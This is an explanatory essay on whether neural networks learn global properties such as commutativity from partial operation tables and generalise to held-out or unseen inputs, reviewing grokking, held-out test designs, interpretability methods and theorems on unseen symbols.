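# Whether neural networks learn properties such as commutativity and generalise beyond the inputs they have seen

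## What a network is shown and what it must infer

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. The examples usually cover only some of the inputs to the function that people want the network to compute. Many functions can fit the same examples, and the network's outputs on the remaining inputs depend on which of them training has produced.

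A global property of a function is one that holds over its whole domain. For example, adding two numbers gives the same sum in either order, and a picture of a chair is still a picture of a chair upside down. Researchers have studied whether networks learn such properties from examples that cover only part of the domain and apply them to new cases, using models that range from tiny networks trained on a single arithmetic table to large language models.

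### Tables and properties

The simplest functions in this research take two inputs from a finite set and return one output. An operation table lists all of a function's values, with a row for each first input and a column for each second input. The function is commutative if f(a,b) = f(b,a) for every a and b, and its table is then symmetric about the diagonal. The pair (b,a) is the mirrored pair of (a,b). Arbital's *Commutativity* describes a commutative function as taking an unordered bag of inputs, which are written in an order only because the notation requires one.

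Commutativity is one case of invariance. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, call a function invariant under a set of transformations if f(gx) = f(x) for every transformation g in the set and every input x. For commutativity, g swaps the two arguments, and for pictures it might be a rotation. If part of the input is irrelevant, meaning that changing it never changes the correct output, then g is any change to that part.

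Many experiments use the table of a group. A group is a set with an operation that is associative, has an identity element (as 0 is for addition) and gives every element an inverse. The operation need not be commutative. The integers modulo 5 form a commutative group under addition, while the ways of shuffling five cards form a group in which the order of two shuffles can change the result.

One counterexample refutes commutativity, but proving it from the table alone requires both members of every mirrored pair, and training data rarely contain them all.

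### An example with 25 cells

Addition modulo 5 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 = 2. Here is its table with the ten cells below the diagonal hidden.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | ? | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | ? | ? | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | ? | ? | ? | 3 |

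Each of the ten hidden cells could hold any of five values, so there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 ways to fill them. All of these agree with the fifteen visible cells, but exactly one is commutative, and the visible cells give no reason to prefer it. A program that stores the fifteen answers and returns 0 for everything else fits them just as well. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024), a textbook on neural networks, uses a look-up table of this sort to separate memorising from learning.

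So something in the learner has to determine the choice. This is usually called inductive bias, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as all the assumptions built into a model, including its architecture.

A learner could fill all ten cells correctly without using commutativity. Every row and column in this table contains each number exactly once, and that property alone also determines the missing entries. Row 1 lacks only a 1. Row 2 lacks a 2 and a 3, and the column under 1 already contains a 2, so the 3 must go in that column. The remaining cells can be filled in the same way, as in Sudoku. Ten correct answers would therefore be strong evidence that the learner had used some regularity of the table, but no evidence that the regularity was commutativity.

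### Training

Each training example pairs an input with its correct output. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct one as a single number, which is lower for better predictions. Gradient descent calculates how the average loss L changes with each weight and moves all the weights w a small step in the direction that reduces L: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this thousands or millions of times.

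Weight decay adds a pull towards zero to each training step, which becomes w ← w − η(∇L(w) + λw), where λ sets the strength of the pull. Among solutions that fit the examples equally well, it favours those with small weights. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in operation tables. Weight decay more than halved the number of examples the networks needed, compared with most of the other adjustments the researchers tried.

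They also named an odd pattern of learning, grokking, in which a network's accuracy on unseen cases jumps long after it has fitted its training examples. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data and no weight decay, the network fitted its training examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. Grokking does not always occur, and for the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data.

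### What the architecture and the encoding supply

A network takes in lists of numbers, so an experimenter must first turn symbols into numbers. One-hot encoding gives each symbol a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Modulo 5, for example, the symbol 3 becomes (0,0,0,1,0). Every two vectors are the same distance apart, so in this encoding 3 is no nearer to 4 than to 0.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) gave their MLPs each pair as two one-hot vectors joined end to end, which makes ten numbers for the modulo-5 table. The pair (1,3) has 1s in the second and ninth places, and (3,1) has them in the fourth and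 seventh. The two inputs have no 1 in common, and separate weights handle a 3 on the left and a 3 on the right, so any link between the two pairs has to come from training.

A transformer, by contrast, processes a sequence of symbols and looks up an embedding for each, a learned vector that is the same wherever the symbol occurs. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual practice of adding a second vector for the position, so a 3 in first place enters as the vector for "3" plus the vector for "first". Attention heads then move information between positions. Each head compares vectors to calculate a weight for every other position, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Without the position vectors, this mechanism could not distinguish between different orders of the same symbols. A transformer can therefore come close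 to commutativity by learning to ignore position, an option the MLP does not have.

Weight sharing, which means using the same learned numbers at several positions, can give a network a property without training. The toy model in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) first adds the embeddings of a and b, then computes its answer from the sum. Since the sum is the same in either order, the model is commutative before training, and its success on mirrored pairs is not evidence that it learned commutativity. Recurrent networks apply the same weights at each step along a sequence, which gives them a similar advantage on tasks where one rule repeats, such as adding long numbers digit by digit.

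### Looking inside

Both a network's outputs and its internal activity give evidence about what it has learned. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity, for instance to predict whether both inputs were even. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) states that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

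A causal intervention goes further by changing the network's internal activity. Suppose a network has learned the modulo-5 table, and a researcher suspects that a particular place in one of its layers holds the first input. The researcher runs the network on 1 + 3, copies the activity at that place into a run on 2 + 3, and checks whether the output changes from 0 to 4. This method is called activation patching. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists causal tracing and interchange interventions among its other names. The primer also warns that cruder interventions, which overwrite activity with zeros or noise, can push a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. A change in output is then hard to interpret.

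### Six kinds of held-out test

Held-out cases are inputs that the experimenter keeps out of training and uses only for testing. The phrase "generalises beyond observed inputs" covers at least six tests, listed here roughly by how far they go beyond the training data.

- Random cells. Power and colleagues chose their training cells at random from the whole table. The network still meets nearly every symbol in both positions, with many partners, so generalising means filling gaps among familiar cases. With half of a large table hidden, about half of the hidden cells have their mirrored pair in the training data.
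- Mirrored pairs. The experimenter trains on (a,b) and tests on (b,a), as in the 25-cell example. The symbols are familiar but their positions may not be: above the diagonal, 4 never comes first, and on the diagonal it does so once. Generalising means carrying an answer across the swap.
- Every pair containing one element. Kvinge and colleagues picked an element and removed every pair that included it. Modulo 5 that deletes a row and a column, nine cells in all, and leaves an unseen element, a symbol that appears in no training example in any position. The network must then handle a symbol whose behaviour it has had no chance to learn.
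- An input that never varied. Abbe and colleagues study functions of inputs that are each +1 or −1, with one input xᵢ fixed at +1 throughout training. Any function f(x) + (1 − xᵢ)Δ(x) then fits the data exactly as well as f(x), whatever Δ is, because the added term is zero whenever xᵢ = 1. At test time xᵢ becomes −1. Whether that should change the answer is something no training example can settle, and on such unseen territory, they write, "all bets are off".
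- A transformation never shown for one class. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, trained networks on handwritten digits in several orientations. Nine of the digits appeared in every orientation and one, say the 5, never appeared upright. Upright 5s then formed a separate test set, alongside an ordinary random one. To pass, a network has to transfer an invariance from nine classes to the tenth.
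- Longer inputs. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), networks learn binary addition on numbers of fewer than 20 digits and face numbers of up to 60. More data of the same kind cannot close this gap, since any training set has a longest example. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, accordingly treat new samples and greater length as two separate axes. Here the network must carry on a procedure past the point where its examples stopped.

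The order is debatable in places. For example, an unseen one-hot symbol is arguably further from the training data than a 21-digit number made of familiar digits. Whatever the order, success on one of these tests does not guarantee success on another.

### Rules, patterns and random test cells

Two learners can give identical answers for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with pictures of stars and moons in which stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. A network could separate the two classes by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules do well on the training pictures and on a random held-out set, which contains the same coincidences, so a score on that set can't show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance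 because the network had learned location.

Operation tables pose the same difficulty. Kvinge and colleagues point out that any model with 100% test accuracy on a commutative operation gives the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a) whenever both are in the test set, "even if it is simply a look-up table".

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, tried to separate the two possibilities by changing which cells they held out. They define a model's reasoning as rule-based if it stays accurate under any reasonable choice of training cells, and as case-based if it fails when similar examples are removed. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on addition of numbers from 0 to 99. With a random split, it scored 100%. They then held out a solid block of 441 cells around 50 + 50, under 5% of the table, and made sure that every number in the block still occurred elsewhere in training.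 Accuracy inside the block dropped sharply. Because the block was symmetric about the diagonal, the mirrored pair of every test cell was also missing from training, so the model could not have used commutativity to find the answers. A similar gap remained when they cut a region out of a modular addition table in a grokking experiment. These results show that the networks depended on nearby examples under that training, but leave open whether some network could learn the rule from the same cells.

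*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives "pattern matching" a narrower meaning. Two fragments of input are equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and swapping one for the other leaves the output unchanged in all of them. The coverage of a training set is every input reachable from a training example by a chain of these swaps, and pattern matching is generalisation within that coverage. For example, when the task is to add three numbers modulo 5, if (1,3) and (2,2) give the same result in the data when followed by 0, a pattern matcher that has seen 1 + 3 + 2 = 1 can infer that 2 + 2 + 2 = 1.

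Under this definition, no two symbols in the two-number table are equivalent, because adding different numbers to the same number never gives the same sum modulo 5. The coverage is therefore just the visible cells. A network that reliably fills in hidden cells of this table, even those hidden at random, has gone beyond pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense, though it may still rely on neighbouring cases in Hu and colleagues' sense.

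Chang and colleagues filled the tables in their experiments at random, so that there would be no commutativity or other regularity to exploit. Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long they trained. No learner could have done better there, since the missing cells of a random table cannot be inferred from the others. For functions that do have structure, they propose two further ways to generalise beyond the coverage. A network may reuse one computation at several positions, or it may exploit a global property of the function, such as commutativity or irrelevant inputs.

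## Commutativity: what counts as having learned it

A researcher who reports that a network has learned commutativity may mean any of five things:

- Consistency. The network gives the same answer to (a,b) and (b,a), whether or not that answer is right.
- Transfer to mirrored pairs. After training on (a,b), the network answers the held-out (b,a) correctly.
- Consistency on an unseen element. The network gives the same answer in both orders even when one of the two symbols appeared in no training example.
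- Similar representation. The network's internal activity for (a,b) resembles its activity for (b,a).
- Use. A mechanism inside the network relies on the symmetry to produce its answers.

Four simple programs show how far these come apart on a table of sums.

| Program | Consistency | Transfer to mirrored pairs | Consistency on an unseen element | Similar representation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
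| Always answers 0 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Stores every cell of the table | yes | nothing held out | nothing held out | no | no |
| Computes the sum | yes | yes | depends on how it treats the new symbol | yes | no |
| Sorts the two symbols, then looks up the sorted pair | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The program that always answers 0 is perfectly consistent but useless for addition. The full look-up table holds 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as separate entries that happen to agree. The adder gets 4 + 3 right without needing the answer to 3 + 4. It combines the numbers in a way that ignores their order, so one could say that it uses commutativity, but only in the sense that it adds correctly.

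The sorter does rely on the symmetry. It turns (4,3) into (3,4) before doing anything else, so it has to store only half the table. It would work equally well on a symmetric table of arbitrary answers, where the adder would fail.

### How many tests consistency takes

A researcher can determine whether a network is consistent on a small table by running it on every mirrored pair. A table with 100 symbols has 9,900 cells off the diagonal, which form 4,950 mirrored pairs. A table for ten-digit numbers has about 10^20 cells, so the researcher has to test a sample of pairs.

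Suppose that a fraction ε of the mirrored pairs violate the law. The chance that n random tests all miss the violations is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 3/ε.

If 0.1% of pairs violate commutativity, a researcher needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding a violation. If 1% do, about 300 tests are enough. If n random tests find no violations, a violation rate above 3/n is implausible.

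This bound holds only for pairs drawn from the same distribution as the test pairs. A network might fail only on very small numbers, which a uniform sample rarely includes but users might type often.

### Consistency on held-out sums

Kvinge and colleagues tested for consistency, consistency on an unseen element and similar representation. They trained MLPs and transformers on 15 groups: addition modulo 64, 67, 100, 256, 257, 508 and 512; the permutations of four, five and six objects; and the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 30, 50, 60, 120 and 240 sides. Only the addition groups are commutative, so the commutativity results come from those. The plots show results for five transformers, each with four attention blocks and four MLP blocks, trained on a random 80% of the 10,000 cells in the table for addition modulo 100 and tested on the other 20%.

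Their measure of symmetric consistency is the fraction of mirrored pairs with both members in the test set for which the network gives both the same answer. Even a look-up table can score 1, so they compared this number with equal-value consistency, which is how often the network gives the same answer to two test cells that have the same correct answer, such as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2.

Symmetric consistency and equal-value consistency both start high, because a barely trained network gives nearly every input the same wrong answer. Both then drop, equal-value consistency much further, and climb back to nearly 1 as the network learns to add. Symmetric consistency climbs faster. Kvinge and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the network may link 3 + 4 to 4 + 3 differently from how it links 3 + 4 to 5 + 2.

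This measure uses only about 198 mirrored pairs. With a random 20% of cells in the test set, both members of a pair have a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance of landing there, and 4% of 4,950 pairs is about 198. About 3,168 pairs are entirely in the training set, and about 1,584 are split between the two sets. If the network is consistent on half of the 198 pairs, the 95% margin of error for a single run is about ±7 percentage points. Even a perfect score on 198 pairs would be compatible with a violation rate of 1.5%.

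The 198 pairs are also the ones the network has seen in neither order. They suit a test of consistency, but a test of transfer would use the 1,584 split pairs, where the network has seen one order and could apply its answer to the other. Ordinary test accuracy combines results from both kinds of pair.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that symmetric consistency compares inputs that share both symbols, while equal-value consistency mostly compares inputs that share none. In a group, if a + b = a + c then b = c, so two different cells with the same sum can share a symbol only if they are mirrored. A transformer with one vector per symbol may treat (3,4) and (4,3) alike simply because both inputs use the same vectors. The non-commutative groups could provide a control. If half-trained networks also tend to give (a,b) and (b,a) the same answer in those groups, where that is often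 wrong, the tendency comes from the shared symbols.

### An element the network never saw

Kvinge and colleagues kept one element, g′, out of training, which removed 199 of the 10,000 cells, and tested whether the network gave the same answer to (g′,g) and (g,g′). The rate of matching answers, called symmetric consistency, fell after the early phase and, unlike on the ordinary test set, never recovered. It stayed above 1/|G| (1% for a group of 100 elements), which they say is the rate expected if the network guessed the two answers independently.

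That baseline is too low if the network gives some answers more often than others. Two independent guesses agree with probability Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of guesses that go to answer i. This equals 1/100 only when all 100 answers are equally common. A network that spreads its guesses evenly over ten answers agrees with itself 10% of the time. One that gives a single answer half the time, and spreads the rest evenly, does so about 25% of the time. Neither network has to detect the swap to reach these rates. Since training never adjusted the network to g′, there is little reason to expect evenly spread guesses.

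A fairer baseline would be how often the network's answer to (g′,g) matches its answer to (h,g′) for a randomly chosen h. If its answers to (g′,g) and (g,g′) matched more often than that, it would show that they depend on the familiar symbol g in the same way whether g comes first or second. But a network that ignores the unfamiliar symbol g′ and responds only to g could also produce this result.

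In their summary table, Kvinge and colleagues mark all three commutativity tests "Yes", including the one with the unseen element, but in the text they write that the networks "appear to learn some notion of commutativity but this is not robust". The results support the more cautious wording.

They found no sign that the networks had learned the identity element, the one that leaves every other element unchanged. Accuracy on sums such as 0 + g rose along with accuracy on all other sums. When they held out an element g completely, no network could reliably give g as the answer to 0 + g. They suggest that a network gains little from this rule because it covers only 2|G| − 1 cells of the addition table, or 199 of the 10,000 in a group of 100, while commutativity applies to the whole table. The test with held-out elements is also demanding, because the network has to match an input symbol that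 never appeared in training to the output symbol for the same element, and one-hot encoding contains no information linking the two.

Results were more mixed for subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group, such as the even numbers modulo 100. Accuracy within a subgroup followed overall accuracy, but probes could generally pick out pairs of elements from a subgroup better than pairs from a random set of the same size. This varied between runs, so networks with similar accuracy could differ internally. Transformers that learned to combine shufflings of five objects within 20 to 50 passes through the data showed no trace of one large subgroup, while those that took more than 100 passes did show a trace of it.

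### Training on one order only

In *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks trained on n+m could also answer m+n. They trained image classifiers to output the total of a sum shown as a picture, such as "6+19". For every n+m in the training set, they put m+n in the test set, which also contained all the doubles n+n. Accuracy on the mirrored sums increased with the range of numbers, to almost 100% for numbers from 0 to 299.

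They concluded that the networks had learned the commutative law, but two of their results suggest that the networks had learned to add. When the numbers ran to 29 or beyond, the networks also got every double right except the smallest and largest, whose totals never occurred in training. A double is the same in either order, so the networks could not have used commutativity to answer it. In a second experiment, the researchers kept both orders of many sums out of training. With numbers up to 299, the networks still passed 90% accuracy after training on only 20% of the pictures. These networks resemble the adder in the table above more than the sorter.

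The architecture also helped. Convolutional image networks apply the same learned filters across the whole picture, so a filter that detects a 6 on the left also detects one on the right.

The errors show why a uniform sample can mislead. In one run with numbers from 0 to 99, the network got 30 sums wrong, all of them close to 0 + 0. Liu and colleagues explain that few sums have very small totals, so the network saw few examples of them.

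They also left out all sums containing one chosen integer, and the networks answered every one correctly. This test is much easier than the one with Kvinge and colleagues' held-out element, because a network that has never seen 47 has still seen the digits 4 and 7 in other numbers. When Liu and colleagues removed every number from 60 to 69, so that no 6 appeared in the tens place, the networks failed.

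### A table with no structure except symmetry

To distinguish a network that sorts its inputs from one that adds them, a researcher can fill a table at random subject only to f(a,b) = f(b,a). A missing cell can then be predicted only from its mirrored partner. Training has to include both orders of many pairs, since otherwise the data contain no evidence that the table is symmetric. With 100 symbols, for example, the network could be trained on both orders of 4,000 pairs and one order of the other 950, then tested on the 950 missing cells. A network that did not use the symmetry would score about 1%.

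Three studies come close to this design. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) used such a table, made by shuffling the answers of a modular addition table while keeping it symmetric. The study tested whether learning to find maximums and medians helps a small transformer learn addition. It held out particular sequences of three numbers but did not keep mirrored pairs apart, so a network could pass by memorising both orders. When trained on a single operation, the transformers had to be slightly larger to learn real addition than to learn the shuffled table. The researchers had predicted that the two sizes would be similar if networks trained on addition alone were memorising the table.

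In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) isolated commutativity using six inputs instead of two. They trained GPT-2 from random weights on expressions whose inputs were drawn from a set of 7, 11 or 13 symbols. One operator was modular addition. Another, written ⊕, gave each collection of six symbols a random answer that was the same in every order. The training set contained only one order of each collection in the test set, so the network could answer the other orders only by treating order as irrelevant.

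The network succeeded when it had enough data. With seven symbols and 3,000 training examples of ⊕ in different orders, it memorised its training set but did not do well on new orders. With between 10,000 and 20,000 examples, its accuracy passed 99%. For 13 symbols there are 12^6 = 2,985,984 expressions without the identity element, so 20,000 examples are less than 1% of them. Accuracy on real addition was no higher than on ⊕, which suggests that the network relied on order-invariance for both and did not compute sums.

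The same network also learned to ignore the identity element, from only about 1,000 examples. This does not contradict Kvinge and colleagues, because Chang, Lin and Wu's training data showed the identity element in every position of many expressions, alongside the same expression without it, and every symbol in the test had appeared in training.

A network could pass such a test by ignoring order everywhere, including where order matters. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) found a case of this in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* They trained BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words, on artificial facts of the form "e is related to f". Half of the relations were symmetric, as "is married to" is, and the facts were otherwise random. BERT completed 98.4% of the held-out mirrored facts correctly. But when a relation was not symmetric, BERT still completed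 the reversed fact with e in nearly every case after seeing a random fact linking e to f.

Kassner and colleagues next added non-symmetric relations, in which e led to f but f led to something else. BERT memorised those facts but treated only 14.85% of held-out facts as non-symmetric. So a high score on mirrored pairs shows that a network has learned commutativity as a property of an operation only if it also respects order in operations where order matters.

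Chang, Lin and Wu had included that control. Three of their operators depend on order, including one that returns the leftmost symbol, and the network scored above 99% on those too. The number of training examples may explain the difference. Their network saw thousands of examples of each operator, while Kassner and colleagues generated 800 instances for each relation and warn that their finding may not hold for much larger training sets.

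None of the three studies ran the plain two-input version with mirrored pairs held out. That test would be most informative for an MLP, because an MLP cannot pass it by learning to ignore position, as GPT-2 and BERT can.

### Whether symmetry makes a table easier to learn

Power and colleagues noticed that their transformers tended to need fewer examples for symmetric operations, such as x + y and x² + xy + y², than for similar asymmetric ones, such as x − y and x² + xy + y² + x. One possible reason is that each example of a symmetric operation also gives the answer for the swapped inputs. If the training set contains a fraction p of the table's cells, a learner that uses this symmetry effectively knows 1 − (1 − p)² of the table, which is 51% when p is 30%. Power and colleagues suggested that the architecture might also contribute, because a transformer can easily learn to ignore position.

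When a network needs fewer examples to learn addition than subtraction, the architecture has to be the reason. Since x − y = x + (−y), the subtraction table is the addition table with its columns in a different order. An MLP with one-hot inputs has separate weights for each symbol in second place, and before training those weights are all drawn at random from the same distribution. Reordering the columns therefore makes no difference to the MLP, and on average it needs as many examples for subtraction as for addition. Addition can be easier only for a network that already treats a 3 in first place and a 3 in second place as related, as a transformer does.

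In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, Tan and Huang (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and tracked how often it gave the same answer to a + b and b + a as training progressed. The network did not obey the commutative law, even on its training data, until it grokked. Tan and Huang had expected it to learn this easy rule before it mastered addition.

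Once the network has fitted a training cell (a,b), its answers to (a,b) and (b,a) agree exactly when it also gets (b,a) right. About 30% of those mirrored cells are also in the training set, and the rest are held out. On training data, then, the measure is mostly test accuracy, so it has to be low before the network generalises. The result still counts against the idea that the network learns commutativity before addition.

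Tan and Huang then added a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for a + b and b + a, and the network generalised sooner. Adding random noise to the inputs also helped, and networks trained that way began to obey the commutative law as soon as they had fitted the training data. Tan and Huang infer that the noise helps because it leads the network to learn the law. But the penalty also adds training data. When a + b is in the training set, requiring the same output for b + a in effect adds a second example, which raises the share of the table used for training from 30% to 51%. More data speeds up grokking in any case. When Power and colleagues trained networks to combine shufflings of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table as training data, removing one percentage point of data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%.

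Adding swapped pairs to the training data often helps a network generalise, but not reliably. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation*, added (b,a) for every (a,b) and tried five symmetric operations modulo 97 with three amounts of data each. In six of the 15 settings the network generalised faster, and in two it generalised where it had failed without the swapped pairs. In three it was slower, and in four it failed either way. For addition with 5,000 examples, the average time to generalise fell from about 27,000 steps to 10,000, but the spread between runs was as large as the average. With 4,000 examples, the average rose from about 15,000 steps to 32,000.

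Two of their accuracy figures hint at a network that had learned the swap and little else. With 3,000 of the 9,409 cells as training data and no swapped pairs added, accuracy on the remaining cells levelled off at 33.5% for addition and 35.3% for multiplication. About 32% of those cells have their mirrored partner in the training set, so a network that could only swap would score about 32%. The match may be a coincidence. Measuring accuracy separately for cells with and without a trained partner would show whether it is.

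Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that networks first memorise, then learn the symmetries of the task, and only then arrange their embeddings in a regular shape, and that the second stage produces generalisation. For modular addition, the symmetries are commutativity and associativity. They measured violations of both by comparing the probabilities the network assigns to each answer for two forms of a sum that should agree, such as a + b and b + a. Across 20 runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy if and only if their violations fell below a certain level.

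Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because a network that adds perfectly cannot violate either law by much. Hwang and Park's training experiments provide better evidence. Penalising violations shortened the time to perfect accuracy more consistently than other methods of speeding up grokking, and by up to a factor of 100 without weight decay. This shows that the symmetries help a network when the experimenter supplies them. Hwang and Park propose that a network without the penalty generalises by finding the symmetries first, but the experiments don't establish this, because the penalty also gives the network information about cells that it would otherwise have had to work out.

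### Similar activity and evidence of use

To test whether a network represents (a,b) and (b,a) similarly, Kvinge and colleagues treated its internal activity for each input as a vector and calculated the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the transformers trained on addition modulo 100, activity was more similar for mirrored inputs than for other inputs with the same sum. Shared symbols could again explain this, since two different inputs with the same sum have symbols in common only if they are mirrored.

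Chang, Lin and Wu fed their network the same symbols in many orders and measured how much its internal activity varied, once with addition and once with each operator that depends on order. As accuracy improved, the activity varied less for addition than for the other operators. The symbols were the same throughout, so they cannot explain this difference, but the answers can, because addition gives one answer for all the orders and the other operators give several. Kvinge and colleagues held the answer fixed but changed the symbols, so neither study held both fixed, as a convincing test would.

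Chang, Lin and Wu also proved that a transformer can be order-invariant for some operators and not for others. In their construction, an attention head averages the vectors of all the symbols, giving every position equal weight. The vector for "+" contains an enormous negative number in the part that encodes position, which makes the position information from every other symbol negligible. The head is left with an average of the symbols' identities, which is the same in any order. If an operator's vector lacks the enormous number, the position information survives. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

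Evidence that a network uses commutativity would have to come from an intervention. For example, a researcher could take a network trained on a random symmetric table, retrain it to give a new answer for (3,4), and check whether its answer for (4,3) also changes while unrelated answers stay the same. The answer for (4,3) would change in a network that sorts its inputs, but not in one that stores each answer separately. The result would be harder to interpret for real addition, because researchers have found that some networks trained on modular addition turn numbers into angles and add the angles, which gives the same total in either order without any rule for swapping.

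## Symbols never seen in training: the argument that some networks cannot generalise

When Kvinge and colleagues kept an element out of training, their networks were only weakly consistent on pairs that contained it. For some kinds of network, more data or a larger model would not help. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued this informally in the 1990s, and later researchers proved a version of it. The proof depends on how the inputs are encoded and which weights the network shares, so at least one of these would have to change for such a network to generalise to unseen symbols.

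### Marcus's even numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, criticised the view that networks can explain human thought without symbols or variables. He argued that people extend universal rules to arbitrary new items, so a network that did the same would have to generalise outside the space of its training examples. The networks popular at the time could not do this. He added that an architecture that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the limitation.

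Marcus's best-known example is the identity function, f(x) = x, on binary numbers. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) uses a five-digit version. The network has to copy its input, so 01010 should produce 01010. It trains only on even numbers, which end in 0, and is tested on odd numbers, which end in 1. Marcus reported that people usually copy the odd numbers without difficulty.

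In a network with no hidden layer, a weight wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. Each training step changes wᵢⱼ in proportion to the error at output i multiplied by the value of input j. The last input is 0 in every training example, so this product is always 0 and the weights from that input keep their random starting values. The correct value of the last output is also always 0, so training adjusts the weights into that output to produce 0. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus used the term training independence for the way such a network learns the weights for each unit separately. Learning to copy the first four digits therefore teaches it nothing about the fifth.

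Mitchell and Bowers trained such a network 100 times. It copied all 16 even numbers correctly but only 12% of the odd ones.

The rule "copy the first four digits and end with 0" fits the even numbers as well as "copy everything" does, so the network has not made a mistake about its data. Mitchell and Bowers suggest that people prefer the second rule because they recognise the same two digits in every position and match each input position to an output position. They imagine removing these clues by using different arbitrary symbols at each position and shuffling the output, so that !h\*7@ might become 8j?:y. People would then struggle to extend the rule to a new symbol. A plain network faces much the same problem, because nothing in its design links the fifth input to the fifth output.

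### The theorem

*Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (Tupper and Shahriari, 2016) turned the informal argument into a theorem, and *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) extended it to more training methods and encodings. Their example is a language of two-letter words in which AA, GG and MM are good and AG, LM and MA are bad. A rule that depends on whether two parts are identical is called an identity effect. Most people who had seen these words would presumably accept YY and reject YZ. Tupper and Shahriari did not know of anyone who had run this exact experiment, but in similar experiments people do extend such rules to new sounds.

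Let L(D,w) be the rating that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let τ be a transformation of words, and let τ(D) be the same data with every word transformed and every rating left as it was. The theorem has two premises:

- Invariance of the learner: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D,w). If the training words and the test word all undergo the same transformation, the rating stays the same.
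- Invariance of the data: τ(D) = D. The transformation leaves the training set as it was.

The conclusion follows in one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D,w).

The learner therefore has to give w and τ(w) the same rating.

For the two-letter words, let τ swap Y and Z in second place only, so that it turns YY into YZ. If no training word contains Y or Z, the data are invariant. In one-hot encoding a word is a list of 52 numbers, and τ swaps the last two. An MLP begins by multiplying this list by a matrix of weights, so swapping the two inputs is equivalent to swapping two columns of the matrix. Both columns start as random draws from the same distribution, and training updates them by the same rule. The learner is therefore invariant too, so it must rate YY and YZ alike.

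Because the starting weights are random, "alike" refers to the distribution of ratings over many training runs. One trained network may rate YY above YZ, but another is just as likely to do the opposite. The result holds for any number of layers and any number of training words, as long as none contains Y or Z. Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved it for gradient descent, with or without weight decay, and for Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

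A single training word can break the invariance of the data. If the training set includes AY, rated bad, then τ turns it into AZ, which is not in the set. The theorem no longer applies, but the network may still fail. *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019) tested MLPs on whether two ten-digit binary vectors were equal. In one experiment, every test vector had appeared in training in both positions, as part of unequal pairs. Accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. It rose to 100% when the researchers added units that made the comparison for the network by calculating the absolute difference between corresponding digits.

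### Encodings that overlap

According to Mitchell and Bowers, both critics and defenders of neural networks commonly assumed that generalisation requires new inputs to share features with old ones. One-hot letters share none, but a distributed encoding represents each letter as a pattern of several active bits, some of which other letters can share. A transformation that swaps the patterns for Y and Z and keeps the other 24 letters fixed then usually distorts the input space. The random starting weights are not distributed the same way relative to the distorted space as to the original, so the proof fails.

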